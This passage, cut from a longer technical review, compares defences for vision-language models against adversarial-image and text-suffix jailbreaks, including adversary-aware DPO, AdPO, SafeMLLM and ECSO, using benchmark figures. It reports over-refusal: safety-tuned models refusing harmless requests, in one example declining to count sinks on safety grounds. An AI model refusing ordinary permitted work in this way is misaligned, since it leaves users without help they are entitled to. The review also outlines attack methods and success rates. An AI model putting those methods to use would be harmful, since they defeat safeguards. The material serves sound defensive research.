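| MM-Vet, Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.9 | 62.5 | 10% |
| OCRBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 500 | 489 | 433 | 491 | 16% |

The last column compares the full method with plain DPO when both use the fixed refusal. On LLaVABench, the full method loses 11.3 points and plain DPO loses 5.1, so nearly half the loss occurs with ordinary safety tuning alone. In the other two rows, the full method reduces performance much more than plain DPO, which has little effect.

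Averaging over all five models gives a steadier picture. These are the average changes from the original model:

| Benchmark | Plain DPO | Full method, fixed refusal | Full method, reasoned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVABench | −3.7 | −12.2 | −2.1 |
| MM-Vet | −1.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | −5 | −26 | −6 |
| MMStar | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

With the fixed refusal, plain DPO accounts for about 30% of the full method's drop in score on LLaVABench and about 20% of its drop on MM-Vet and OCRBench.

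The rest of the drop can't be attributed to the attack alone, because the full method also has an extra training stage, fewer epochs of preference training and, on LLaVA-1.5, a $\beta$ ten times smaller than plain DPO's. The loss-only variant is a better comparison because it has the same listed settings as plain DPO and adds only the attack. On LLaVABench, adding the attack lowers the score by 2.8 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.7 on InternVL2, but raises it by 0.6 on Qwen2-VL. On MM-Vet, the score doesn't fall on LLaVA-1.5, but it falls by 2.7 points on InternVL2 and 9.5 on Qwen2-VL. The attack therefore probably does some harm, though Qwen2-VL's scores move in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, both of which test open-ended answers.

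Supervised tuning on safe responses, without any attack, also lowers Qwen2-VL's LLaVABench score, from 88.0 to 74.6, almost as low as the full method's 74.2. Stage one of the full method is nearly the same training, but with perturbed images. The reference-only variant, which includes that stage, keeps more of the LLaVABench score than supervised tuning does on Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, but less on LLaVA-1.5. Much of the loss may therefore come from teaching the model one refusal sentence, with or without perturbed images.

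### Refusals or worse answers

Weng and colleagues measure false refusals directly only through the false-harm rate, the share of harmless MM-Vet questions flagged as harmful, which they used to choose $\alpha$. They don't explain what does the flagging or whether a flag always means the model refused. They show the rate only in plots and give no value for plain DPO to compare it with.

Even so, the plots suggest that refusals explain only part of the drop in the MM-Vet score. The false-harm axis for Qwen2-VL is marked from 2% to 4%. A refusal loses at most the full marks for that question, so refusing 4% of the questions can lower the score by at most 4 points. The full method lowered it by 10.8. If the plotted rates apply to the finished model, most of the drop must come from worse answers, perhaps shorter or vaguer ones. But the plots might show the model only after stage one. Someone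 could settle the question in an afternoon by reading the answers.

A low false-harm rate on MM-Vet would also be weak evidence that a model answers harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Most of the benchmark's questions don't touch on such subjects, so a model could answer nearly all of them and still refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

### What reasoned responses recover, and the control that is missing

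Replacing the fixed refusal with GPT-4o's reasoned responses recovers most of the usefulness that the full method loses, between 80% and 87% in the three examples above. Safety falls slightly. On LLaVA-1.5, text jailbreaks succeed 3.2% of the time instead of 0.2%, and composed images succeed 2.0% of the time instead of 0%.

LLaVA-1.6's OCRBench score drops from 500 to 433 when the model trains on the fixed refusal, but only to 491 when it trains on reasoned responses. The loss looks more like a change in how the model responds than damage to its ability to read text in images, because such damage should not have depended much on how the refusals were worded.

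However, Weng and colleagues never trained a plain DPO model on the reasoned responses. For LLaVABench on LLaVA-1.5, the comparison has a hole in it:

| | Plain DPO | Adversary-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Reasoned responses | not tested | 57.7 |

Without the fourth score, we can't separate the effect of the responses from the effect of adversarial training. Reasoned responses probably help plain DPO by less than the 9.5 points they add under adversarial training. If the gain were the same, plain DPO with reasoned responses would score 63.9, well above the original model's 59.5. The same assumption gives 72.2 for Qwen2-VL on MM-Vet and 547 for LLaVA-1.6 on OCRBench, also far above the original scores. A smaller gain under plain DPO would mean that the fixed refusal is especially harmful in combination with adversarial training.

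The total loss of usefulness is clearer than its cause. If plain DPO with reasoned responses scores no higher than the original model, then adding adversarial training lowers the score by at most 1.8 points in this table. A developer choosing between the two methods would still want the missing score for plain DPO with reasoned responses. On Qwen2-VL, where plain DPO already lowers the per-request attack's success rate to 6.0%, even a small loss of usefulness might not be worth the extra protection.

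### Why MMStar hardly moves

MMStar scores barely change under any of these methods, and on some models they rise. Weng and colleagues say only that the benchmark is less sensitive to safety alignment. Its multiple-choice format is a likely reason. Simple rules extract the model's choice, so an answer that has lost detail scores as well as a full one. The format also looks nothing like the harmful requests in the training data, so it is less likely to trigger a refusal. The benchmark has 1,500 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.3 points, larger than almost all the average changes one might hope to detect.

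Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, give a similar warning about ordinary safety training. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on five preference datasets, and its MMStar scores afterwards were between 51.9 and 54.7, compared with 54.4 before training. Safety training on one of those datasets lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMStar score by only 2.1 points. Checking only MMStar would have missed most of the damage, because the same training lowered the model's score on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 55.2 to 44.5.

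On general performance, plain DPO does better than the full adversary-aware DPO method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark when both use the fixed refusal. With reasoned responses, the full method does better in 7 of the 20, and several of the gaps are tiny. These scores support the paper's limitations section, which says that the method "can inevitably compromise" general performance, over its abstract, which claims that the method beats the baselines on "both safety alignment and general utility".

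Weng and colleagues also present the balance as a radar chart, in which a larger area is supposed to mean a better method. Three of its seven axes measure safety, so gains in safety can hide losses in usefulness. The area also depends on the order of the axes, which is arbitrary.

### How well AdPO sees clean images

AdPO's results on clean images are much better. Liu and colleagues put their encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and compared it with the original CLIP encoder and with FARE, an earlier robust encoder. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2 and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs. The perturbation budget is 4/255, twice that used in training.

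| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

When captioning clean images, AdPO loses 0.2 points while FARE loses 5.6, and AdPO is also more robust. Performance on reading small text drops slightly more, as one might expect if robustness means relying less on fine detail. On POPE, which tests whether the model claims to see objects that aren't there, LLaVA-1.5 scores 84.5 with the original encoder, 83.7 with AdPO and 80.8 with FARE.

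These figures come from 500 randomly chosen images, without error bars. For an accuracy near 74%, the standard error on 500 questions is about 2 points, so a loss of 0.9 on VQAv2 is indistinguishable from no loss. (Testing every encoder on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but the paper doesn't report how often the encoders disagree.)

The results carry over to Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't use a CLIP encoder. Its clean caption score goes from 124.3 to 124.8 with AdPO and to 118.5 with FARE. Its clean VQAv2 score goes from 84.3 to 84.1 with AdPO and to 73.8 with FARE. Under attack, its VQAv2 score is 48.5 with AdPO and 34.7 with FARE, though the paper doesn't give the attack budget for this test.

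TinyLLaVA, the small model that Liu and colleagues used to train the encoder, is an exception. Its VQAv2 accuracy on clean images falls from 69.5 to 65.2, while its caption score rises from 90.3 to 91.2. Oddly, it loses more on VQAv2 than LLaVA-1.5, even though TinyLLaVA was trained together with the encoder and LLaVA-1.5 received it afterwards. AdPO's training prompts ask only for descriptions of images, which could explain why captions improve and short answers to questions don't, but not why LLaVA-1.5 doesn't show the same drop.

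AdPO is also only partly robust. Its accuracy on VQAv2 falls from 73.6 on clean images to 52.3 at an attack budget of 2/255, 37.6 at 4/255, 22.5 at 8/255 and 14.9 at 16/255. By 8/255 it has lost more than two thirds of its clean accuracy. AdPO stays ahead of FARE throughout, with FARE falling to 10.1 at 8/255 and 3.1 at 16/255.

### An earlier set of figures

The 2025 preprint of AdPO reports weaker results than the published version for a model trained with the same budget of 2/255. In the preprint, AdPO's COCO score is 114.3 on clean images and 40.7 under attack at 4/255, while the figures for FARE are identical in both versions. The gap between versions is larger on VQAv2, where AdPO scores 34.1 at 2/255 in the preprint, slightly below FARE's 34.9, and 52.3 in the published version.

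Liu and colleagues added confidence weighting to the loss between the two versions, which could account for the improvement. Their ablation seems to confirm this, but it may have changed the perturbation budget used in training as well as the weighting. Its scores without the weighting, 70.0 on clean images and 41.1 under attack, match those the preprint lists for a model trained at 4/255, so the researchers may have reused them. The preprint's model trained at 2/255 scored 71.9 and 34.1. Measured against that model, the weighting would have a smaller benefit on clean images and a larger one under attack than the ablation suggests.

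The preprint also contains the best evidence that AdPO trades clean performance for robustness. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 2/255 to 4/255 improved its caption score under attack at 4/255 from 40.7 to 47.8 but lowered its clean score from 114.3 to 109.2. The same change lowered FARE's clean score from 109.9 to 102.4. The published version trains only at 2/255, so its nearly perfect clean scores apply to a small budget. Developers who need protection against larger perturbations should expect a larger drop in clean performance.

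### Testing for false refusals

Neither group ran a dedicated test of false refusals. Adversary-aware DPO clearly needs one, and AdPO would also benefit from one. After AdPO training, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 8 of 40 jailbreak requests on clean images, down from 14. If that drop is real, the model may also have become more cautious about harmless requests.

*MOSSBench* (2024) is an early test of this kind for images. Its 300 harmless image-text pairs fall into three groups, which *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists as exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. A set of this size gives a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If a model refuses 15 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two control sets of the same size, so it is sensible to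 pool results from several tests.

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, built a larger test that suits adversary-aware DPO well. They drew 1,200 harmful instructions as images, made a harmless version of each, and asked models to "Describe the image." They also added rotated, shrunken and otherwise altered copies to see whether small changes affect whether a model refuses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused to describe 0.5% of the unaltered harmless images and 20.9% of the harmful ones. Weng and colleagues train models to refuse requests drawn as text, so refusals of the harmful images will probably rise sharply after their training.

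It is debatable whether that would be a fault. Ren and colleagues count these refusals as excessive because describing a picture is a harmless task. Their ideal response describes the image and warns about the text without passing on dangerous details. The best of their 18 models did this only 12.9% of the time. A developer who wants the model to refuse such images should look mainly at the harmless versions.

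Attaching an image, even a blank one, can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same requests with and without a blank white picture. On three of four commercial models, the picture raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing 12% of them to 63%. Refusals of neutral requests rose by no more than 2 points on three of the four commercial models. Three open models showed no such effect, but Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of sensitive-sounding requests rose by about 30 points.

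Adversary-aware DPO could teach a model to refuse requests that come with a blank image, because 40 of its 200 harmful training pairs consist of a harmful request and a blank image. The model could also learn to refuse when an image contains the kind of optimised noise used in the harmful training images. A good test would therefore send each harmless request four times: without an image, with a blank one, with a relevant photograph, and with a perturbed copy of that photograph.

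Wording can produce the same kind of shortcut. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that a safety-tuned LLaVA-1.5 refused harmless questions when "Share" replaced "What". The training data linked "Share" with refusals and "What" with answers. In Weng and colleagues' data, the harmful requests come from HarmBench and the ordinary ones from LLaVA-Instruct, so they probably differ in style as well as in harm. Rephrasing harmless test questions as HarmBench-style commands would show whether the model has learned to refuse based on style.

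*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) gives a rough baseline for refusal rates before any extra training. It pairs harmless questions with harmful images, and 9 of its 10 models refuse fewer than 26% of these pairs. They refuse fewer than 7% of the questions when there is no image.

### Counting refusals

The way a study counts false refusals can favour one kind of training over another. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a detector that looks for fixed phrases. These include obvious refusals such as "I cannot", but also "self-care" and "harm reduction", which appear in helpful answers. The paper therefore treats its false-refusal rates as upper limits.

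For adversary-aware DPO, such a detector could overcount refusals by a model trained on reasoned responses, because the model may answer the question and add a warning that the detector mistakes for a refusal. Refusals are easier to recognise when a model has been trained on "Sorry, I can't do that". A judge that reads the whole answer is more reliable, ideally with people checking a sample from each model.

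### A fair comparison

The first step is to complete the table above by training four versions of each model: plain and adversary-aware DPO, each with fixed and with reasoned responses. All four should train on the same ordinary examples, since the full method uses 500 of them in stage one and plain DPO apparently uses none. The open-ended benchmarks should get the most weight because the losses appear there.

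Each version also needs several training runs. If the scores on LLaVABench's 60 questions had a standard deviation of 25 points, their average would have a standard error of about 3 points, before counting variation between runs. Wu and colleagues average their safety results over three runs with different random seeds, and three is a reasonable minimum. Three runs of all four versions would take less than a day on the two GPUs Weng and colleagues used, based on their timings for LLaVA-1.5 and assuming that an iteration is one update.

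To compare refusals, the evaluator should give every version the same harmless requests and look at the ones on which two versions differ. Zhang, Feng and colleagues use McNemar's test on these requests to check whether one version refuses more of them than the other, beyond what chance would explain. If one version refuses 20 requests that the other answers, and answers only 4 that the other refuses, the difference is convincing even if their overall refusal rates are close.

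Finally, a single pair of scores can make a model that refuses too much look safe, or one that refuses too little look useful. Wu and colleagues found that safety and false refusals don't always rise together. As they increased their training data from 1,000 examples to the full 53,101, the safety score on Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 87.9 to 96.9, while the false-refusal rate rose from 4.1% to 8.9% and then fell to 6.3%. To compare adversary-aware DPO with plain DPO, an evaluator could train each version at several values of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ and plot attack success against false refusals. If the adversarial curve lies below the plain one, the method offers more safety at the same rate of false refusals. If the curves overlap, a developer could get the same result by tuning plain DPO to refuse more often.

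## Choosing between this method and other ways to harden the model

Developers who need more protection than plain DPO gives have alternatives to putting the attack inside a preference loss. They can use an image encoder that perturbations affect less, train refusals under attack with a simpler loss, or leave the weights unchanged and add defences that run while the model is in use. These options guard against different failures, so the choice depends partly on what the model is for.

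### Robust image encoders

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual baseline. It trains a copy of the CLIP encoder so that a perturbed image gets nearly the same features as the clean image had originally:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The notation and the inner attack are the same as for AdPO. FARE needs only photographs, not harmful requests, labels or a language model. Because the new encoder's features stay close to those of the original, a developer can put it into a finished model without retraining the rest.

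Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's features limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained on perturbed images from the start, using captioned pictures from the web. They then trained LLaVA around the new encoder, first fitting the connector and then tuning on instructions. In one version, they also ran an attack during instruction tuning, using three PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely.

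The table gives average caption scores (CIDEr) on two datasets and average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The attack has a budget of 8/255. It targets several correct answers, trying to make each less likely, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
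|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Original CLIP, attacked during tuning | 54.8 | about 1 | 36.5 | about 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Adversarially pretrained, attacked during tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The pretrained encoder is the same size as LLaVA's original one, so its advantage over FARE doesn't come from a bigger network, but it did have far more training data. If FARE was plugged into the finished model, as the paper's term "plug-and-play" suggests, retraining the language model could also explain part of the gap. Malik and colleagues find that AdPO improves on FARE but stays similarly limited under the strongest attack. They take this as a limit on preference optimisation for encoders, but the difference in pretraining data is an equally good explanation.

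Attacking the model during tuning made LLaVA worse with its ordinary encoder, yet adversary-aware DPO works well on LLaVA-1.5 with the same encoder. This is probably because the tasks differ. Captioning requires image information that the perturbed features may no longer contain, while a model can refuse a typed request whatever the image features look like. Adversary-aware DPO therefore probably doesn't help a model recognise what an attacked image shows. Weng and colleagues don't test this, because they measure ordinary performance only on clean images.

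A developer also has to choose the encoder carefully. One adversarially trained only on ImageNet scored 54.3 on clean captions and 7.3 under attack, worse than FARE, though it is also a smaller network. To screen encoders before a full training run, Malik and colleagues fit a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's, then check whether the mapped features still match perturbed images to the right text labels. The encoders that did well on this check also did better inside LLaVA. A good encoder should then stay frozen during adversarial tuning, because updating it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

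Robust encoders also give some protection against jailbreaks. Malik and colleagues report that their models produce much less toxic text under white-box image attacks, even without training on harmful requests. But an encoder that resists noise can still read a harmful request drawn in a picture. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, an earlier version of *E$^2$AT*, tested encoders trained with FARE's method against such pictures. The attack success rate fell only from 36% to 34% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 42% to 38% on Bunny, but it fell from 32% to 4% on mPLUG-Owl2.

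### Adversarial refusal training without a DPO-style reference

Weng and colleagues released their preprint within weeks of two other papers on adversarial training against jailbreaks of vision-language models, and all three groups claim to be first. The other two papers are by Lu and colleagues and by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), whose *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* presents a method called SafeMLLM.

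SafeMLLM doesn't perturb images during training. It puts eight extra token embeddings before the typed request, in the place where an image would go, and eight after it, where an attacker might add a suffix. The inner loop adjusts these 16 vectors for 40 steps. Write $x'$ for the request with the adjusted vectors around it, $y_w$ for a refusal, $y_l$ for a harmful opening such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", and $y_u$ for a good answer to an ordinary question $x_u$. The outer loop minimises

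$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x') \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x') - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')\big) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The attack minimises the first two terms with $y_w$ and $y_l$ swapped, so it tries to make the harmful opening likely in itself and also more likely than the refusal. Contrary to the earlier suggestion that nobody had trained a vision-language model against this difference in likelihood, Yin and colleagues have done so.

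The data take little work to collect. Yin and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and 500 ordinary image-text pairs, and had GPT-4-turbo write the refusals and harmful openings in varied wording. Nobody had to produce a complete harmful answer. Training takes about four hours on one A100.

The main image test in the SafeMLLM paper optimises a single image on 25 requests, with no limit on the perturbation, and tries it on 100 others. SafeMLLM training cuts the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75% to 6%, whereas the rate is 88% after training with VLGuard, an ordinary safety-tuning method. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate falls from 59% to 0% with SafeMLLM and to 36% with VLGuard. Optimised text suffixes succeed 62% of the time on the original 7B model and never after SafeMLLM training. The paper doesn't report an attack that computes a separate image for each request,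 which was the harder test for most models in the work of Weng and colleagues.

Overall performance on ordinary tasks changes little. The MM-Vet score rises from 32.2 to 32.5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and falls from 29.8 to 29.1 on InstructBLIP-7B. But InstructBLIP's score for reading text in images drops from 22.6 to 13.5, while its score for language generation rises from 17.6 to 26.3.

The loss term for ordinary questions is essential for some models. Without it, GPT-4-turbo's rating of InstructBLIP-13B's answers to such questions drops from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10, while LLaVA-13B's rating drops only from 7.45 to 7.29. In one example, a model trained without the term refuses to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety and well-being.

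Yin and colleagues also compared their extra embeddings with perturbations of a real image's pixels and of activations inside the language model. The success rates are for the same universal image attack:

| What training perturbs | 7B, seconds per iteration | 7B, attack success | 13B, seconds per iteration | 13B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plus embeddings after the request | 84.4 | 5% | 263.6 | 0% |
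| Activations inside the language model | 55.7 | 10% | 192.4 | 3% |
| Embeddings before and after the request | 20.7 | 6% | 38.7 | 0% |

The pixel version passes all 576 tokens of a LLaVA image through the language model at every attack step. SafeMLLM replaces them with eight tokens, which takes less compute, and on this test it protects about as well. Its advantage may not carry over to attacks that tailor an image to each request.

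Even adversarial training on text alone helps. Yin and colleagues trained the language model with Xhonneux and colleagues' text-only method, then reconnected the image encoder. The universal image succeeded 9% of the time on LLaVA-7B, close to the 6% with SafeMLLM, but 50% of the time on MiniGPT-4-13B, compared with 0% with SafeMLLM. After text-only training, requests drawn in images also still succeeded 22% of the time on LLaVA-13B.

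Lu and colleagues train the connector and the language model against perturbed images and optimised text suffixes together. They pair 520 harmful requests with ImageNet photographs and mix in ordinary instruction data. One loss term trains the model to refuse under attack, and another trains it to keep giving good answers on clean inputs. A running average of each loss sets its weight, so the larger loss counts for more.

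Their method has a reference model, but it doesn't work like the one in DPO. The added term is

$$\alpha\big[W_{\text{n}}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{n}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{n}}^{\text{ref}}) + W_{\text{a}}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{a}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{a}}^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{n}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{a}}$ are the losses on normal and attacked inputs, and $W_{\text{n}}$ and $W_{\text{a}}$ are their weights. If the reference is frozen and the weights count as constants within an update, the reference losses have no gradient. The whole term then just multiplies the ordinary gradient by $1+\alpha$. It can't keep the model near the reference. In DPO the reference sits inside the logistic function, so it affects how strongly each pair is trained.

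The average success rate over five kinds of attack falls from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA-1.5, from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench rises from 54.5% to 57.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and falls from 65.0% to 61.5% on mPLUG-Owl2. However, the paper assumes an attacker who can only query the model, and these benchmarks don't include images optimised against the trained weights. The results therefore can't show whether the method resists such images, which are the attack adversary-aware DPO was built for.

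Combined training was also less effective than training the connector alone against requests drawn as text on LLaVA-1.5. Training only the connector, to keep perturbed features close to clean ones, cut the success rate of these attacks from 36% to 4%, while combined training left it at 18%. Combined training worked better against attacks using pictures related to the request, with a success rate of 0% compared with 16% for connector training alone.

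### What the preference loss adds

SafeMLLM and the full version of adversary-aware DPO use similar losses. Apart from the kind of perturbation, the first and last terms of SafeMLLM's loss are the stage-one loss of Weng and colleagues with $\alpha = 1$. The middle term is the adversary-aware DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that assigns both responses equal probability. SafeMLLM applies all the terms at once instead of in two stages.

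Yin and colleagues provide some evidence that comparing the two responses is useful. When they removed the comparison from both the attack and the training loss, the universal image's success rate rose from 0% to 23% on MiniGPT-4-13B and from 0% to 18% on InstructBLIP-13B. LLaVA-13B stayed at 0%, which they attribute to the safety training its language model already had. Some of the increase on the other two models may come from the weaker attack used in training, since they didn't test the two changes separately.

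Training on the comparison alone made both responses very unlikely, and the model produced strings of word fragments. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. It happened even though the loss has a logistic function, possibly because each new attack closes the gap between the responses again, so the loss never stays flat for long. The learning rate, 50 times that of Weng and colleagues, could have made it worse. Keeping a separate term for the refusal's likelihood solved the problem.

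A reference model might also solve that problem, but it mainly changes how strongly the loss widens the refusal's lead over the harmful answer. Suppose this lead is 5 in log-probability under attack, and 16 in the reference model on the clean image. SafeMLLM's comparison term widens the lead with a strength of $0.1 \times \sigma(-5)$, or about 0.0007. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's strength is $0.1 \times \sigma(1.1)$, or about 0.075, which is over a hundred times greater. DPO therefore trains the model towards a much larger lead, which ought to help against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

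None of these papers isolates that benefit. Weng and colleagues include a baseline that trains on the difference in log-probability alone, but it probably also had less training, so it doesn't settle the question. A proper test would train one model with SafeMLLM's loss and another with adversary-aware DPO, using the same pairs and pixel perturbations, then attack both with a separate image for each request. For now, the evidence is stronger for the attack and the direct training on refusals than for the reference model.

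### Defences at use time

Weng and colleagues include one defence that needs no training, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), which their paper misspells as ESCO. The model first answers as usual, then checks its answer for harm. If it finds any, it turns the image into a written description and answers again from the text alone, so the safety training of its language model can take effect.

On LLaVA-1.5, ECSO reduces the success rate of per-request images from 84.0% to 25.0%, somewhat better than plain DPO's 33.0%. It does worse than plain DPO on Qwen2-VL (13.5% against 6.0%) and InternVL2 (42.0% against 33.5%). It also does poorly against composed images, which still succeed between 31.2% and 47.0% of the time on the three models.

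ECSO barely changes most scores on ordinary tasks, as expected, because it steps in only when an answer looks harmful. On LLaVA-1.5, MM-Vet goes from 29.9 to 30.5 and LLaVABench from 59.5 to 58.9. An exception is InternVL2's OCRBench score, which drops from 799 to 726, compared with 772 after adversary-aware DPO with the fixed refusal. The check may be wrongly flagging answers about text in images. ECSO would then answer from a written description of the image, which could easily leave out the words the question asks about.

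Adding random noise to each image before it reaches the model is simpler still. Malik and colleagues found that this raised LLaVA's captioning and question-answering scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise disrupts the attacker's pattern. For ordinary CLIP features, it raised the cosine similarity between attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. The benefit survived an attack that averaged its loss over many noisy copies, but the researchers say it doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. These tests also measured image understanding, not refusals. Adding a warning about possible tampering to the prompt helped very little.

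These defences can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it privately can leave out the noise or the harm check. They make more sense for a hosted service, where an attacker may optimise an image on a similar open model but can't remove the steps the provider adds.

### Online reinforcement learning

All the training methods above use responses written or collected beforehand. Weng and colleagues leave it to future work to combine adversarial training with online methods such as PPO and GRPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a reward function scores them. This would help because the harmful answers would be ones the current model actually gives, which fixed preference pairs may not contain.

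The attack could also keep the reward informative. GRPO samples a group of responses to each request and compares each reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If each of eight responses has a one-in-three chance of being harmful, the group contains both harmful and harmless responses 96% of the time, but if the chance is 0.5%, this falls to 4%. A model that already refuses plain requests would therefore learn little from them, while a perturbed image that sometimes works would make mixed groups common again.

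PGD needs a gradient, which a judge's verdict on sampled text doesn't provide. A developer could work around this by using a harmful answer from an earlier sample as the attack's target and replacing it as the model changes. Sampling and judging would add to the compute needed for training. The reward would also have to penalise needless refusals, or the model could easily score well by refusing everything.

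### Why the results don't give a ranking

| Method | Parts trained | Harmful training data | Image test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary-aware DPO | LoRA correction to the model | 200 pairs | Separate image per request: 84.0% to 0.5% |
| SafeMLLM | Connector and language model | 100 requests | One image for all requests: 75% to 6% |
| Lu and colleagues' method | Connector and language model | 520 requests | Request drawn as text: 36% to 18% |
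| ECSO | None | None | Separate image per request: 84.0% to 25.0% |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | Connector and language model | None | Attacked caption score: 1.1 to 41.6 |

Only adversary-aware DPO and ECSO were tested in the same way. The tests of the other methods differ in the attack, the budget and the judge, and these differences greatly affect the results even without a defence. Weng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both ran the universal image attack from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* on the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. It succeeded 64.5% of the time in one paper and 42.5% in the other. Yin and colleagues used only 40 requests, none from HarmBench, and had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers.

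After training, that attack succeeds 5.0% of the time against adversary-aware DPO and on none of the 40 requests against SafeMLLM. The 95% confidence interval for zero successes in 40 requests extends to 8.8%, so SafeMLLM may be no safer. Utility scores are also hard to compare across the two papers. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 29.9 on MM-Vet in one and 32.2 in the other, a bigger gap than many of the losses attributed to safety training. Comparing each method's change from its own baseline helps with this but doesn't correct for a weaker attack.

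### Conditions that favour each choice

Adversary-aware DPO suits a developer who is releasing weights, expects attackers to optimise an image for each harmful request, and already has preference pairs. It has the most direct evidence of working against that attack. SafeMLLM's results suggest that mixing ordinary examples into the second stage as well as the first would be worthwhile.

SafeMLLM is a good option when compute is limited or when optimised text is as much a concern as images. It needs less harmful data and trains on one GPU in an afternoon. Before relying on it, the developer should attack the finished model with a separate image for each request. If the language model has already had adversarial training on text, the developer should run that test before any further training, because the model may need less extra work.

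Refusal training is unsuitable for a model that has to describe or answer questions about images that someone may have altered. A developer who can retrain the connector and language model should start with an adversarially pretrained encoder. If the developer can only swap the encoder in a finished model, AdPO is a better choice than FARE because it scores better on both clean and attacked images.

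A provider that keeps its weights private can begin with defences at use time, which it can add quickly and remove if they cause trouble. It still needs ordinary safety tuning, because ECSO, one such defence, stops few composed images. When both refusals and accurate perception matter, a robust encoder with adversarial refusal training on top is the natural combination, though none of the studies here tests it. The encoder may already weaken the attack, so the developer should check that PGD still finds harmful answers during training, and raise the perturbation budget or the number of steps if it doesn't.
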